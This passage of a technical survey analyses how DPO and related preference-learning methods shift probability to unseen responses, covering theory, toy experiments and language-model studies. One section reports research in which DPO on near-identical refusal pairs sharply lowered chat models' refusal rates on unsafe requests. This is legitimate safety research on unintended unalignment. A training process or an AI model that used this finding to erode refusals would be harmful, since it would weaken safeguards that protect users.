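Global coverage is enough for DPO if its implicit rewards are accurate. Song and colleagues prove that if these rewards have a mean squared error of ε over the reference model's responses, the DPO policy scores at most a constant times *C*√ε below the best policy on the RLHF objective.

Without global coverage the guarantee disappears, even if ε is tiny. This is a generous setting for DPO, because the rewards must be accurate even in the offset that cancels from every comparison. Song and colleagues still construct a policy that fails:

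1. There are three responses. The reference model gives all its probability to *y*₁ and *y*₂, and none to *y*₃.
2. The best policy π* also gives *y*₃ nothing, because it multiplies the reference model's probabilities by finite factors.
3. Let the implicit rewards of *y*₁ and *y*₂ both fall short of the true rewards by √ε. An implicit reward is β times a log-ratio, up to an offset, so both probabilities equal their values under π* times exp(−√ε/β).
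4. These two probabilities now add up to less than 1, and *y*₃ receives the remainder.
5. The log-ratio of *y*₃ is infinite. The reverse KL is therefore infinite too, and the RLHF objective is minus infinity.

Both rewards are wrong by the same amount, so the margin between them is correct. With unlimited data from a Bradley–Terry judge, this policy would reach the lowest possible DPO loss. The construction is Rafailov and colleagues' group move with a limit on its size.

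Within that limit, the policy can still give *y*₃ substantial probability. With an error of 0.01 in each implicit reward and β = 0.1, that probability is 1 − exp(−0.1), or about 9.5%. With the same error, it is 63% at β = 0.01 and 2% at β = 0.5, so a weaker penalty increases the effect of the error.

Suppose the reference model gives *y*₃ a probability of 10⁻⁹ instead of zero. The response then contributes

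$$0.095 \times \log\frac{0.095}{10^{-9}} \approx 1.75 \text{ nats}$$

to the reverse KL. If *y*₁ and *y*₂ have equal rewards, their slightly negative log-ratios bring the total down to 1.66 nats. The implicit reward of *y*₃ could easily be wrong by 2, but *y*₃ has only a billionth of the weight in the average that defines ε. An accuracy test on the reference model's responses would miss it.

IPO has the same weakness, even if training finds the exact minimum of its loss on unlimited data. Take a reference model that gives *y*₁ and *y*₂ half each, and judges who prefer *y*₁ 80% of the time. At β = 0.1 the minimum requires *y*₁ to be about 20 times as likely as *y*₂, and requires nothing else. The policies (0.953, 0.047, 0) and (0.476, 0.024, 0.5) both qualify. (Song and colleagues print the log of the required ratio as *p*/β, where *p* is the probability that a judge prefers *y*₁. Counting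 the pair in both orders gives (*p* − ½)/β, which is the value used here. Their argument works with either.)

The forward KL can also be very large. In another of their constructions, the implicit reward is correct for every response except one, which has probability 1/*n*⁴ under the reference model and a reward that is too high by *n*. With *n* = 10, the mean squared error under the reference model is only 0.01. But if all true rewards are zero and β = 0.1, the policy gives that response nearly all its probability, so the forward KL is about 91 nats and the reverse KL about 9.

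### What a bounded reward model guarantees

The construction does not apply to RLHF if the reward model's scores all lie between −*R′* and *R′*. By the formula for the optimal policy, each log-ratio equals the score divided by β, minus log *Ẑ*, where *Ẑ* is *Z(x)* computed from these scores. The first term is at most *R′*/β. *Ẑ* is a weighted average of exponentials that are all at least exp(−*R′*/β), so log *Ẑ* is at least −*R′*/β. Each log-ratio is therefore at most 2*R′*/β, and so is the reverse KL, which is their average over the policy's responses. With *R′* = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20 nats. This bound holds for the exact solution, which PPO only approximates.

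The RLHF guarantee depends on the reward model's scores having a limited range. Song and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scores could also cause infinite drift in RLHF, but they consider this unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalise scores. DPO's implicit reward is a scaled log-ratio, which has no natural limit. The guarantee would also cover DPO if we could discard every policy whose reverse KL exceeds 2*R′*/β. Song and colleagues' hybrid method, HyPO, approximates this by adding a KL penalty on fresh samples.

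Song and colleagues show that with bounded rewards, RLHF needs only local coverage. Raheja and Pochhi use this separation between RLHF and DPO to explain why PPO beat DPO in experiments on preference data with little variety. It may be part of the explanation, but at ordinary settings of β the constants in both guarantees are too large to predict what happens in practice. Log-ratios of up to 20 allow a response to become 485 million times more likely, and the RLHF guarantee multiplies the reward error by this factor. Guaranteeing a shortfall of about 1 would therefore require a typical reward error of two billionths. The DPO guarantee is much weaker, because a response with probability 10⁻³⁰ under the reference model makes *C* at least 10³⁰.

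### Whether training finds the bad policies

Infinite drift can't occur in an ordinary language model, because its softmax final layer gives every token, and therefore every finite response, a positive probability. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) also rules it out in its definition of DPO, by assigning the worst possible value to any policy that produces a response the reference model can't. Finite drift is still a problem, as with the response with probability 10⁻⁹.

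The proofs establish that such a policy exists and has low loss, but they don't show that training would reach it. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, write that it is unclear whether DPO can output the policy that Song and colleagues construct. Starting training from the reference model rules out many of the minima.

With the contradictory labels, for example, the reference model is a minimum of the loss. The gradients from the two labels cancel there, so training on both together would never move the model away from it.

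The simplest model to analyse is a lookup table with a separate adjustable score, or logit, *z*(*y*) for every response. A softmax over all the logits gives the probabilities. Its normalising constant cancels in the margin:

$$\log \pi(y_c) - \log \pi(y_r) = z(y_c) - z(y_r)$$

When the policy is a table of logits, each gradient descent step raises the chosen response's logit, lowers the rejected one's and leaves all others unchanged. Unseen responses can gain or lose probability together, but their proportions to one another never change. Training therefore cannot produce Policy B from the four-response example, in which 80% of the probability moved to one rare response while the common one's share shrank, even though the loss permits it.

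Raheja and Pochhi argue for the coverage separation on the grounds that responses missing from the data give no gradient signal. This is true of a tabular policy, but a language model computes every probability from the same parameters, so a step on one pair also changes the probabilities of responses that appear in no pair. Training can therefore produce policies like B, and Rafailov and colleagues did see a small network move probability to unseen sequences after training on a single preference. Where the probability goes depends on how the network generalises, so we can't predict it from the null space alone.

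### When shared parameters help

Shared parameters can fully constrain unseen responses. In an example by Song and colleagues, each response has two features, which are (1, 0) for *y*₁, (½, ½) for *y*₂ and (0, 1) for *y*₃. The policy can only reweight these features. The reference model gives each response a probability of one third, and the dataset compares only *y*₁ and *y*₂.

Let the true reward be 1 times the first feature plus 10 times the second, which gives rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10. (Song and colleagues print the weights the other way round, but then *y*₁ would be the best response and *y*₃ would fall, contrary to what they conclude.) The margin between *y*₂ and *y*₁ determines the difference between the two weights, and nothing else affects the policy. With unlimited data and β = 10, DPO therefore has a single solution:

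| Response | In the dataset | True reward | Reference model | DPO policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *y*₁ | yes | 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| *y*₂ | yes | 5.5 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| *y*₃ | no | 10 | 0.33 | 0.49 |

Both responses in the dataset lose probability, including the one judges usually preferred. That probability goes to the unseen response, as it should, because the unseen response is the best of the three. Someone looking only at the log-ratios on the pair would see likelihood displacement and might think training had gone wrong.

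The dataset never contains *y*₃, so coverage measured by probability ratios fails. But Song and colleagues note that coverage can also be defined by whether the features in the data span all the directions in which responses differ. In this example they do, and if the data contain *y*₁ and *y*₂ equally often, the corresponding constant is 10, which is manageable.

The calculation assumes that the features of *y*₃ determine its reward. If *y*₃ were a terrible response with the same features, DPO would raise its probability by exactly as much.

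An example by Huang and colleagues shows how little the data may reveal about this. It has four responses, labelled common, rare A, rare B and poor. The reference model gives them probabilities ½, 1/(2*n*), 1/(2*n*) and (*n* − 2)/(2*n*) respectively, where *n* is the number of pairs in the dataset. The model can express only two reward functions. Both give the common response a reward of ½ and the poor one 0. The first gives rare A a reward of 1 and rare B 0, and the second does the reverse. In this example, the first function is the true one.

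With *n* = 10, there is a 12% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. Both reward functions then fit the data equally well, and DPO may learn the wrong one. If it does, at β = 0.1 the probability of rare B rises from 5% to 94%, and that of the common response falls from 50% to 6%. Every response in the dataset becomes less likely, and the reverse KL is 2.6 nats.

If DPO had converged to the right function, rare A would have received the 94%. The log-ratios on the dataset and the reverse KL would be the same. Samples from the policy would show the drift in both cases, but someone would have to read them to learn whether it was good or bad.

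One proposed remedy adds a supervised term to the DPO loss that rewards the policy for keeping the reference model's responses likely. Huang and colleagues prove that this does not solve the problem in general. In the four-response example, the reference model gives the two rare responses the same probability, so the extra term has the same value for both candidate policies and the loss still doesn't favor either one.

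### When the network can't express the true reward

In those examples, the network could represent the true reward. Gopalan and colleagues drop that assumption. They prove that, with unlimited Bradley–Terry data, DPO selects the implicit reward that the network can express and whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the dataset.

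In their example, a single parameter θ controls three responses, whose probabilities are proportional to *e*^θ, *e*^−θ and 1. Training starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. The true rewards are 2, 3 and 1, so the second response is best. Almost every preference pair, however, compares the first response with the third. Their rewards differ by 1, so DPO sets βθ close to 1. For β = 1, the probabilities become about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24.

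The probability of the best response has fallen from a third to 9%, although it appears in hardly any pairs. The average reward has also dropped, from 2 to 1.85. If most pairs had compared the first two responses instead, θ would be close to −0.5 and the probability of the best response would rise to 51%. So the loss does determine the probability of a rarely compared response here, but that probability depends on which other pairs are in the dataset.

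Neither drift nor coverage is the problem in this case. The reverse KL is only 0.27 nats, and no response can become more than three times as likely as it was under the reference model. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage is not sufficient for DPO to find the best policy. This is consistent with Song and colleagues' theorem because the theorem assumes accurate implicit rewards, which this network can't provide.

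The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number for each response in the training data. These numbers absorb the part of the reward that the network can't express, which would otherwise distort the policy.

### Penalising the ratio instead of its logarithm

As the discussion of coverage showed, the reverse KL can be small even when a probability ratio is huge, because it depends only on the ratio's logarithm. In the example with a reference probability of 10⁻⁹, making *y*₃ another thousand times rarer under the reference model would add only about 0.66 nats to the KL.

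Huang and colleagues propose the chi-squared divergence as a stronger measure:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

The chi-squared divergence, *D*, grows with the ratio itself and comes to about 4.5 million in the same example. It also appears in a bound on reward error. Suppose a reward model has a mean squared error of ε when it compares pairs of the reference model's responses. Huang and colleagues prove that its average error when comparing the policy's responses with the reference model's is at most about √((1 + *D*)ε). A small reverse KL gives no comparable guarantee.

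Their method, χPO, replaces the logarithm of the ratio *z* in the DPO loss with *z* + log *z*. This corresponds to an RLHF objective with both a KL and a chi-squared penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and *R*, the best policy under the KL penalty alone can multiply a response's probability by up to exp(*R*/β), which is about 22,000 for *R* = 1 and β = 0.1. Under the combined penalty, the limit is 1 + *R*/β, or 11, up to a constant factor.

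In the example with two rare responses, χPO can settle on the wrong reward function just as DPO can, but the damage is smaller:

| | Reference model | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common response | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Rare B, wrongly favoured | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Reverse KL (nats) | 0 | 2.6 | 0.6 |

Huang and colleagues also compared χPO and DPO on summarizing Reddit posts, using a Pythia model with one billion parameters and GPT-4o as the judge. At β = 0.05, the win rates after one pass through the data were 56.5% for χPO and 55.8% for DPO. After four passes, they fell to 48.0% for χPO and 38.0% for DPO. At β = 0.005, the win rates after four passes were 51.6% for χPO and 0.5% for DPO. χPO also had a much lower reverse KL at the same β. This is partly by design, since χPO applies a second penalty at the same β, but DPO's 0.5% win rate at the lower β is still striking.

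The new function does not remove the flat directions, though. With the contradictory labels, the χPO loss is lowest when *z* + log *z* is the same for *y*₁ and *y*₂. Because this function always increases with *z*, the two ratios must then be equal, so (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) is still a minimum. The guarantee for χPO avoids the problem by assuming a family of policies whose implicit rewards stay within a fixed range on all responses, including unseen ones. Huang and colleagues suggest clipping to enforce this, but the clipping in their loss acts only on the pairs in the dataset.

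Other recent theory does not assume a fixed dataset. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses how many samples DPO needs when the policy being trained supplies the responses. It also describes XPO, a variant of DPO by Xie and colleagues that deliberately explores new responses during training. XPO's guarantee depends on how well the best possible source of data could cover the policies being considered. The guarantee can therefore still be useful when the reference model covers those policies poorly, because XPO can collect the missing responses itself.

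## Small experiments in which every response can be counted

The proofs don't show whether training would ever reach the policies they construct. Researchers can check this in a setting with only a few possible responses. There they can track the probability of every response at every training step and compute the reverse KL as a short sum, with no sampling error.

### Drift when no response is missing

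A model can drift even when the preference data includes every possible response. Tang and colleagues demonstrate this with a three-action bandit, in which the policy makes a single choice among three responses. The example comes from *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, by Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, which introduced IPO. The dataset contains all three possible pairs in equal numbers. In these pairs, *y*₁ always beats *y*₂ and *y*₃, and *y*₂ always beats *y*₃. The reference model gives each response a probability of one third.

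Tang and colleagues trained policies on this dataset with six losses at β = 1. The policy converged to *y*₁ alone with DPO's logistic loss and with the exponential and Savage losses, also from the literature on classification. It stayed closer to the reference model with IPO's squared loss, SLiC's hinge loss and a truncated squared loss, which is zero beyond the target margin.

Because the labels never disagree, only the squared, truncated squared and hinge losses ever stop rewarding larger margins. The end points can be worked out exactly:

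| Loss (β = 1) | *y*₁ | *y*₂ | *y*₃ | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Hinge, truncated squared | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Logistic, exponential, Savage | → 1 | → 0 | → 0 | → 1.10 |

DPO ends at a reverse KL of log 3 (1.10 nats), the largest possible with this reference model. Every response is in the data, so missing coverage can't be the cause.

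The contrast depends heavily on β. At β = 0.1 the target margins are ten times as large, and the squared loss also gives *y*₁ a probability of 0.999. The contrast also assumes unanimous labels, which are unrealistic. Tang and colleagues expect the logistic loss to behave reasonably in practice, where preferences are almost never deterministic. For a single pair at β = 1, one dissenting label in ten limits DPO's best margin to log 9, or about 2.2.

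### A penalty that is low in the wrong place

Tang and colleagues give an example in which they shift a three-humped curve by *c*. The reference humps are Gaussians centred at −0.8, 0 and 0.8, with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The offline regulariser has local minima at large shifts, although the reverse KL is zero only at *c* = 0. They estimated both quantities from 2,000 samples.

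We can work out a simplified version by hand. Suppose all the data lie close to 0 and 0.8, in equal amounts, and the policy has shifted by *c* = 0.8. Its left hump sits on the reference's middle hump, and its middle hump sits on the reference's right hump. The log-ratio is therefore log(0.3/0.4) = −0.29 near 0 and log(0.4/0.3) = +0.29 near 0.8. Half the squared margin averages only 0.08, and a small shift in either direction would increase it, so this is a local minimum.

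But the policy's right hump has moved to 1.6, where the reference has almost no density. The average log-ratio there is 32. With 30% of the policy's probability in that hump, the reverse KL is about 9.6 nats. Data near −0.8 would have revealed the shift, because the policy now has almost no density there and the log-ratio is −32.

Tang and colleagues plotted these curves but did not train a policy on them. DPO starts at *c* = 0, where the penalty is lowest, so the other minima matter only if the preference part of the loss first pushes the policy far from there.

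### A tree with 27 paths

Rafailov and colleagues did train a policy, a small recurrent network that chooses one of three actions at each of three steps. It chooses each action given the ones before it, much as a language model chooses tokens. The choices form a tree with 27 possible paths.

They first fine-tuned the network on three demonstrations. The preference dataset contained only one pair, drawn from those demonstrations, and none of the other 25 paths. They then trained with DPO, IPO and SLiC, each at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, and tracked the probabilities of the paths throughout.

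The pair generally lost probability during training, and much of it moved to a few of the unseen paths. The pattern was similar for all three losses and across the fifty-fold range of β. This fits the null-space argument, since β scales the margin but doesn't determine which unseen responses receive the lost probability.

In the main DPO run at β = 0.1, the policy seemed to keep much of its probability on the chosen path. Rafailov and colleagues repeated the run three times, and the amount that went to unseen paths varied. They attribute this to the many minima of the loss, though random differences in how each run started could also contribute. The results are curves without summary statistics, so we can't tell from them how often DPO moves probability to unseen paths or how much it moves on average.

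Still, nobody constructed these policies to make a point about minima. Ordinary gradient training reached them, starting from a fine-tuned reference model.

The experiment reports probabilities, not drift. One of the 25 unseen paths is the third demonstration, which the reference model had learned to produce. Suppose the reference model gave each demonstration a probability of 0.3 and divided the remaining 0.1 equally among the other 24 paths. The pair would lose all its probability whether the policy moved entirely to the third demonstration or to one of the other 24 paths, but the reverse KL would be 1.2 nats in the first case and 5.5 nats in the second.

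### Eight prompts and eight responses

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove that the policies PPO can reach with a learned reward model are only some of those that minimise the DPO loss. They then test whether the extra minima matter in practice, using eight prompts and eight responses. Each response is the best answer to exactly one prompt. The policy and the reward model are small feed-forward networks, and the randomly generated preference dataset covers only some of the response pairs for each prompt.

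After training, DPO gave some of the missing responses a higher probability than the reference model did. In the case Xu and colleagues single out, the probability rose from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also gave high scores to some missing responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low and learned the best answers. Xu and colleagues attribute this to PPO's explicit KL penalty, which acts on responses the policy generates. They do not report β, the number of training steps or any repeat runs for this test.

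The rise to 0.23 could not happen if the policy were a table of logits trained by plain gradient descent, starting from a reference model that gave all eight responses the same probability. Each step would add as much to the chosen logit as it took from the rejected one, so the average logit would never change. For a fixed average, the total that normalises the softmax is smallest when all logits are equal, as they are at the start of training, so the total could only grow from there. An unseen response would keep its old logit, so its probability could only fall.

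In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the probability doubled, probably because the network shares weights across prompts. Every response is the best answer to some prompt, so training makes it more likely for that prompt and can also make it more likely for others. A reference model that strongly favoured the rejected responses could also explain the rise, but this seems less likely because a probability of 0.11 among eight responses is close to an even split (0.125).

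The change is a small drift. A rise from 0.11 to 0.23 implies a reverse KL of at least 0.06 nats for that prompt, though changes to the other seven responses could add more. A policy that always gave the unseen response would reach only 2.2 nats. If the reference model gave the best answer a probability of one eighth, a policy that always gave that answer would reach 2.1 nats. PPO may therefore have drifted further than DPO while learning the better policy.

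### A milder test without the problem

In *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) dispute both parts of this case. Xu and colleagues illustrate their proof with a reference model that never gives a third response and a DPO policy that gives it 90% of the time. Ma and colleagues reply that gradient training can't produce this policy. Each gradient step changes a probability in proportion to its current value, so a probability of exactly zero stays at zero. They are right about the illustration, but the argument doesn't extend to a softmax, which never gives a probability of exactly zero.

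Their other objection is experimental. They built a version with 20 prompts and 20 responses in which preferences fade gradually with distance from the best answer. In Xu and colleagues' design, by their account, one answer is right and all others are equally wrong. They then removed a share of the prompt–response combinations from the training data:

| Combinations removed | Average reward of the DPO policy |
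|---|---|
| none | 4.28 |
| 20% | 3.98 |
| 40% | 4.71 |

Reward did not fall steadily as more combinations were missing, and Ma and colleagues saw no apparent problem with unseen responses. They suggest that the effect may be specific to the extreme design. A plausible reason is that graded preferences let a network infer the quality of a missing response from its neighbours, as in the earlier example with shared features.

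This is decent evidence that missing data need not do harm, but weaker evidence about drift, because average reward can stay steady while probability moves. The test also used β = 1, ten times the usual value, which requires much smaller margins.

### When the chosen response rises and then falls

In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) trained a three-layer network with DPO for 500 epochs on a toy problem with four prompts and ten responses. Four responses were chosen answers, one for each prompt, four were rejected answers, and two never appeared in the data. The chosen responses became more likely at first, then less likely, while the unseen ones became more likely.

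Yan and colleagues explain the reversal through the derivatives of the loss. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the derivative with respect to that probability becomes very large, while the derivative with respect to the chosen response's probability shrinks. This can't fully explain the reversal, because the derivatives with respect to the two log-probabilities are always equal and opposite, and in a table of logits the chosen response's probability would keep rising. The fall again requires shared weights, through which lowering one response's probability can also lower another's. Yan and colleagues make a similar point about real models, where chosen and rejected responses often share tokens.

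They also varied the initial probability of each chosen and rejected response, using 0.12 to imitate data from the model itself and 0.02 to imitate data from elsewhere. When both kinds of response started at 0.12, the problem was mild. The probability of the best response peaked at about 0.6, and little probability went to the unseen responses. Yan and colleagues take this as a reason to train on the model's own samples.

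Different starting probabilities complicate the comparison of drift. The two unseen responses together start at 0.04 when the other eight are at 0.12 each, but at 0.84 when the other eight are at 0.02 each. A policy that moved entirely to the unseen responses, keeping their proportions, would have a reverse KL of 3.2 nats in the first case and only 0.17 in the second. When the data come from elsewhere, a large shift to unseen responses may just return the policy to ones that were already likely under the reference model.

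### What changes at full size

Small experiments exaggerate how readily DPO moves probability away from the responses in the data. Rafailov and colleagues say they chose a single preference pair to exaggerate the shortage of data. Yan and colleagues say their model amplifies effects that are harder to see in real training, where DPO typically makes one pass through the data instead of 500. A network with ten outputs also generalises differently from a language model trained on large amounts of text, so these experiments can't be used to predict which unseen responses would gain probability in a language model.

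The same designs limit how large the drift can become. With three responses that are equally likely under the reference model, the reverse KL can't exceed 1.10 nats, and in Xu and colleagues' setting the unseen response could contribute at most 2.2 nats. But a language model has vast numbers of responses with probabilities below 10⁻³⁰, and if one of them became common, its log-ratio would be close to 70 nats.

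*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a small experiment on a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has half a billion parameters. The experiment uses 500 responses sampled from the model. The preferred set contains the five most likely correct responses, and the rejected set contains five incorrect ones. The model's most likely response is in neither set. During DPO training, the average log-probability of the preferred set rose, but so did the log-probability of the omitted response. The paper argues that probability tends to move to outputs that were already likely. Such a shift adds much less to the reverse KL than an equal shift to a rare response.

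In a language model, however, researchers can follow only the responses they choose to score. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) tracks the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses and finds that it gradually declines under DPO. The paper infers that responses outside the data gain probability, and attributes this partly to the DPO loss, whereas Xu and colleagues attribute it to offline training. When responses are long, the pair loses only a negligible amount of probability, so the decline doesn't show how far the policy has drifted.

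## Where probability goes in language models during DPO

During DPO, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses often both fall, with the rejected ones falling faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, which cites six earlier papers that observed it. Researchers have also measured the log-probabilities of responses outside the pair to find out which ones become more likely instead.

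### When the chosen response falls

As in the small experiments, the chosen response can fall only because it shares parameters with the rejected one. Let *s_c* and *s_r* be the gradients of the chosen and the rejected response's log-probability. A small step of plain gradient descent on the pair moves the parameters along *s_c* − *s_r*, which changes the log-probabilities of the chosen response and of any other response *z* in proportion to

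$$\Delta \log \pi(y_c) \propto \|s_c\|^2 - s_c \cdot s_r, \qquad \Delta \log \pi(z) \propto s_z \cdot (s_c - s_r)$$

The chosen response's probability falls when *s_c* · *s_r* is larger than the squared length of *s_c*, which can only happen if *s_r* is longer than *s_c*. Gradients tend to be longer for responses with more tokens or less probable ones, so we should expect displacement when the rejected response resembles the chosen one but is longer or less likely. By the second formula, any response whose gradient has a positive dot product with *s_c* − *s_r* gains probability, even if it is not in the dataset.

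Razin and colleagues work this out for the last stage of a language model. The model summarises the text so far in a hidden vector *h*, and each token's logit is the dot product of *h* with that token's own vector *W*. They treat *h* as directly trainable. For a pair of single-token responses, the chosen token's log-probability then changes in proportion to

$$(W_c - \overline{W}) \cdot (W_c - W_r) + \big(1 - \pi(y_c) + \pi(y_r)\big)\|h\|^2$$

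where the bar marks an average over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The second term comes from training the token vectors and is never negative. With *h* frozen it is the only term, and the chosen token cannot fall. Displacement therefore comes from changes to *h*, which affect every token's logit at once.

### Preferring "No" can raise "Yes"

Razin and colleagues tested this using prompts with single-token answers. Each prompt gives a statement and asks whether the model would say it. After supervised fine-tuning, they ran 100 steps of DPO at β = 0.1 on each of ten prompts separately. They kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step.

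When DPO trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the model's probability for "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, measured at the largest fall in each run. By step 5, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average, and "Yes" was among the three fastest-rising tokens in all eight runs that were kept.

A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose token vectors measure only agreement, with +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". If "No" is chosen over "Never", the difference between their vectors is +1, so training pushes *h* towards agreement. A step of size δ raises the logit of "Yes" by δ and lowers those of "No" by δ and "Never" by 2δ. The margin between "No" and "Never" grows, which lowers the loss, but "Yes" gains the most. Real token vectors have far more dimensions, but in every model and pair Razin and colleagues checked, the difference between the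 two vectors lay mostly at right angles to the chosen token's vector.

But the surge in "Yes" was brief. By step 25, a lowercase "no" with a leading space had gained 0.90 in probability, and by step 100 most of the probability was on this token and on "No" with a leading space. Some of the other falls were also temporary. In Llama-3-8B, trained to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39 at one point but finished about 0.86 above its starting probability. Razin and colleagues report the largest fall between any two steps, which can be large even when the token gains probability overall.

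The forward-KL interpretation relies on supervised fine-tuning, but similar falls in probability also occurred in models that had skipped that stage. This is further evidence that the falls don't depend on it.

### Losing refusals

The same thing can happen with full responses. Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using about 370 prompts from the SORRY-Bench safety benchmark. Each model wrote two responses per prompt, and a judge model labelled each one as a refusal or a non-refusal. The researchers marked refusals as preferred over non-refusals, and used a reward model to choose the preferred response when both had the same label. Both models already refused most requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals.

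After one pass of DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Training on near-identical refusals had moved probability to compliant responses. Razin and colleagues used the largest learning rate that kept training stable, 50 times the rate in their single-token tests, so a lower rate might have reduced refusals less.

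To predict which pairs cause this, they derived the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Add up the hidden vectors along the chosen response to get *H_c*, and do the same along the rejected response to get *H_r*. Then

$$\text{CHES} = H_c \cdot H_r - \|H_c\|^2$$

This is the gradient condition with its sign reversed and hidden vectors in place of gradients. Their theorem gives each pair of positions its own coefficient, and this version simplifies it by setting all the coefficients to one. In the models they checked, about 69% of the coefficients were positive.

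The CHES score still predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues sorted pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset by CHES, took five groups of 512 pairs ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained on each group separately. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its chosen responses fell, and in the lowest groups it rose. Edit distance, which an earlier paper had proposed as a predictor, did not predict displacement. CHES partly reflects length, since high-scoring pairs tend to have longer rejected responses, so Razin and colleagues used a length-normalised version to filter the refusal data.

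| Training on the refusal task | Chosen log-probability, Gemma | Chosen log-probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
| with a supervised term added to the loss | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| on clear refusal versus compliance pairs from other models | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |
| on the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose more than with the supervised term |

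In the last row, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell nearly as much as in the first row for Gemma, and over half as much for Llama, yet the models refused more often. Anyone monitoring the log-ratio of the chosen responses would have suspected the same problem in both cases.

Some of the benefit of filtering may come from training less. Five per cent of the pairs is about 18, which makes a single update at the stated batch size of 32, compared with about twelve for the full set. But training on the clear pairs from other models also avoided the problem, and that dataset was not filtered. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, refusals dropped as much as with the full data. Together these results are good evidence that similar pairs cause the problem.

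Filtering discards the similar pairs. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose ComPO in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*. ComPO learns from these pairs without applying a margin loss to them.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, scored a much wider range of responses. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs, and every 25 updates they measured the log-probabilities of several kinds of response to 500 of the training prompts:

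- the chosen and rejected responses, and ChatGPT's rephrasings of each;
- chosen responses to other prompts;
- unrelated English sentences;
- random words, and the chosen response with its words shuffled.

The chosen response, its rephrasings, and rephrasings of the rejected response all lost probability during DPO. Rephrasings of the chosen response fell faster than the chosen response itself, because DPO pushes up only the exact text in the dataset. They fell more slowly than rephrasings of the rejected response, so the preference carried over to similar wording, but only as a slower decline.

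The model's most likely next tokens did gain probability. At each position along the chosen response, Ren and Sutherland took the token with the highest probability under the model, then added up the log-probabilities of these tokens. The sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. These tokens don't form a response the model would write, because each one follows the chosen text rather than the model's own earlier picks.

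Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect and trace it to the softmax. Suppose a training step only pushes down one token *r*. With step size η, the logits change as follows:

$$z_r \to z_r - \eta(1 - \pi_r), \qquad z_i \to z_i + \eta\,\pi_i \quad \text{for every other token } i$$

Each of the other tokens gets a boost in proportion to its current probability, so the likeliest one gets the biggest boost. Here is one step with η = 1 that pushes down a token with a probability of only 0.01:

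| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| most likely | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| second | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| third | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| pushed down | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The pushed-down token had almost no probability to lose, so nearly all of the most likely token's gain came from the second and third most likely tokens, neither of which had been rejected.

In a table of logits, the upward push on the chosen response exactly cancels these boosts. In a language model, this happens only while the two responses share the same opening. Once they diverge, the preceding text is different in each, so the direct push at positions in the rejected response is only downward. Shared parameters carry over some of the upward push from the chosen response, but not enough to cancel the boosts fully.

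Squeezing moves probability to tokens that were already likely, which adds little KL per token, but the KL accumulates over a response. If Ren and Sutherland's sums had covered 100 positions, the top token's typical probability would have risen from 0.32 to 0.53. If the same token stayed on top at each position and the other tokens kept their relative proportions, the KL would be 0.09 nats per position, or about 9 nats over the response.

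The effect is worst when the rejected response is already very unlikely, as it often is when another model wrote it. Ren and Sutherland tested this by fine-tuning on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, which makes the rejected ones more likely. The probability of other responses then fell more slowly during DPO. ChatGPT preferred the resulting model to the ordinary one in 47% of comparisons before DPO and 69% after four epochs of DPO. Claude preferred it in 47% and 60%.

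Later work examines the push on the rejected response more closely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, attributes the effect to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates well from the preferred ones. The DPO loss on such a pair is small and its gradient should shrink too, but the paper argues that the rejected response's contribution to the gradient often stays too large and noisy. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* attributes the effect to directions in which the loss curves sharply, where downward updates on the rejected response make prediction errors grow quickly.

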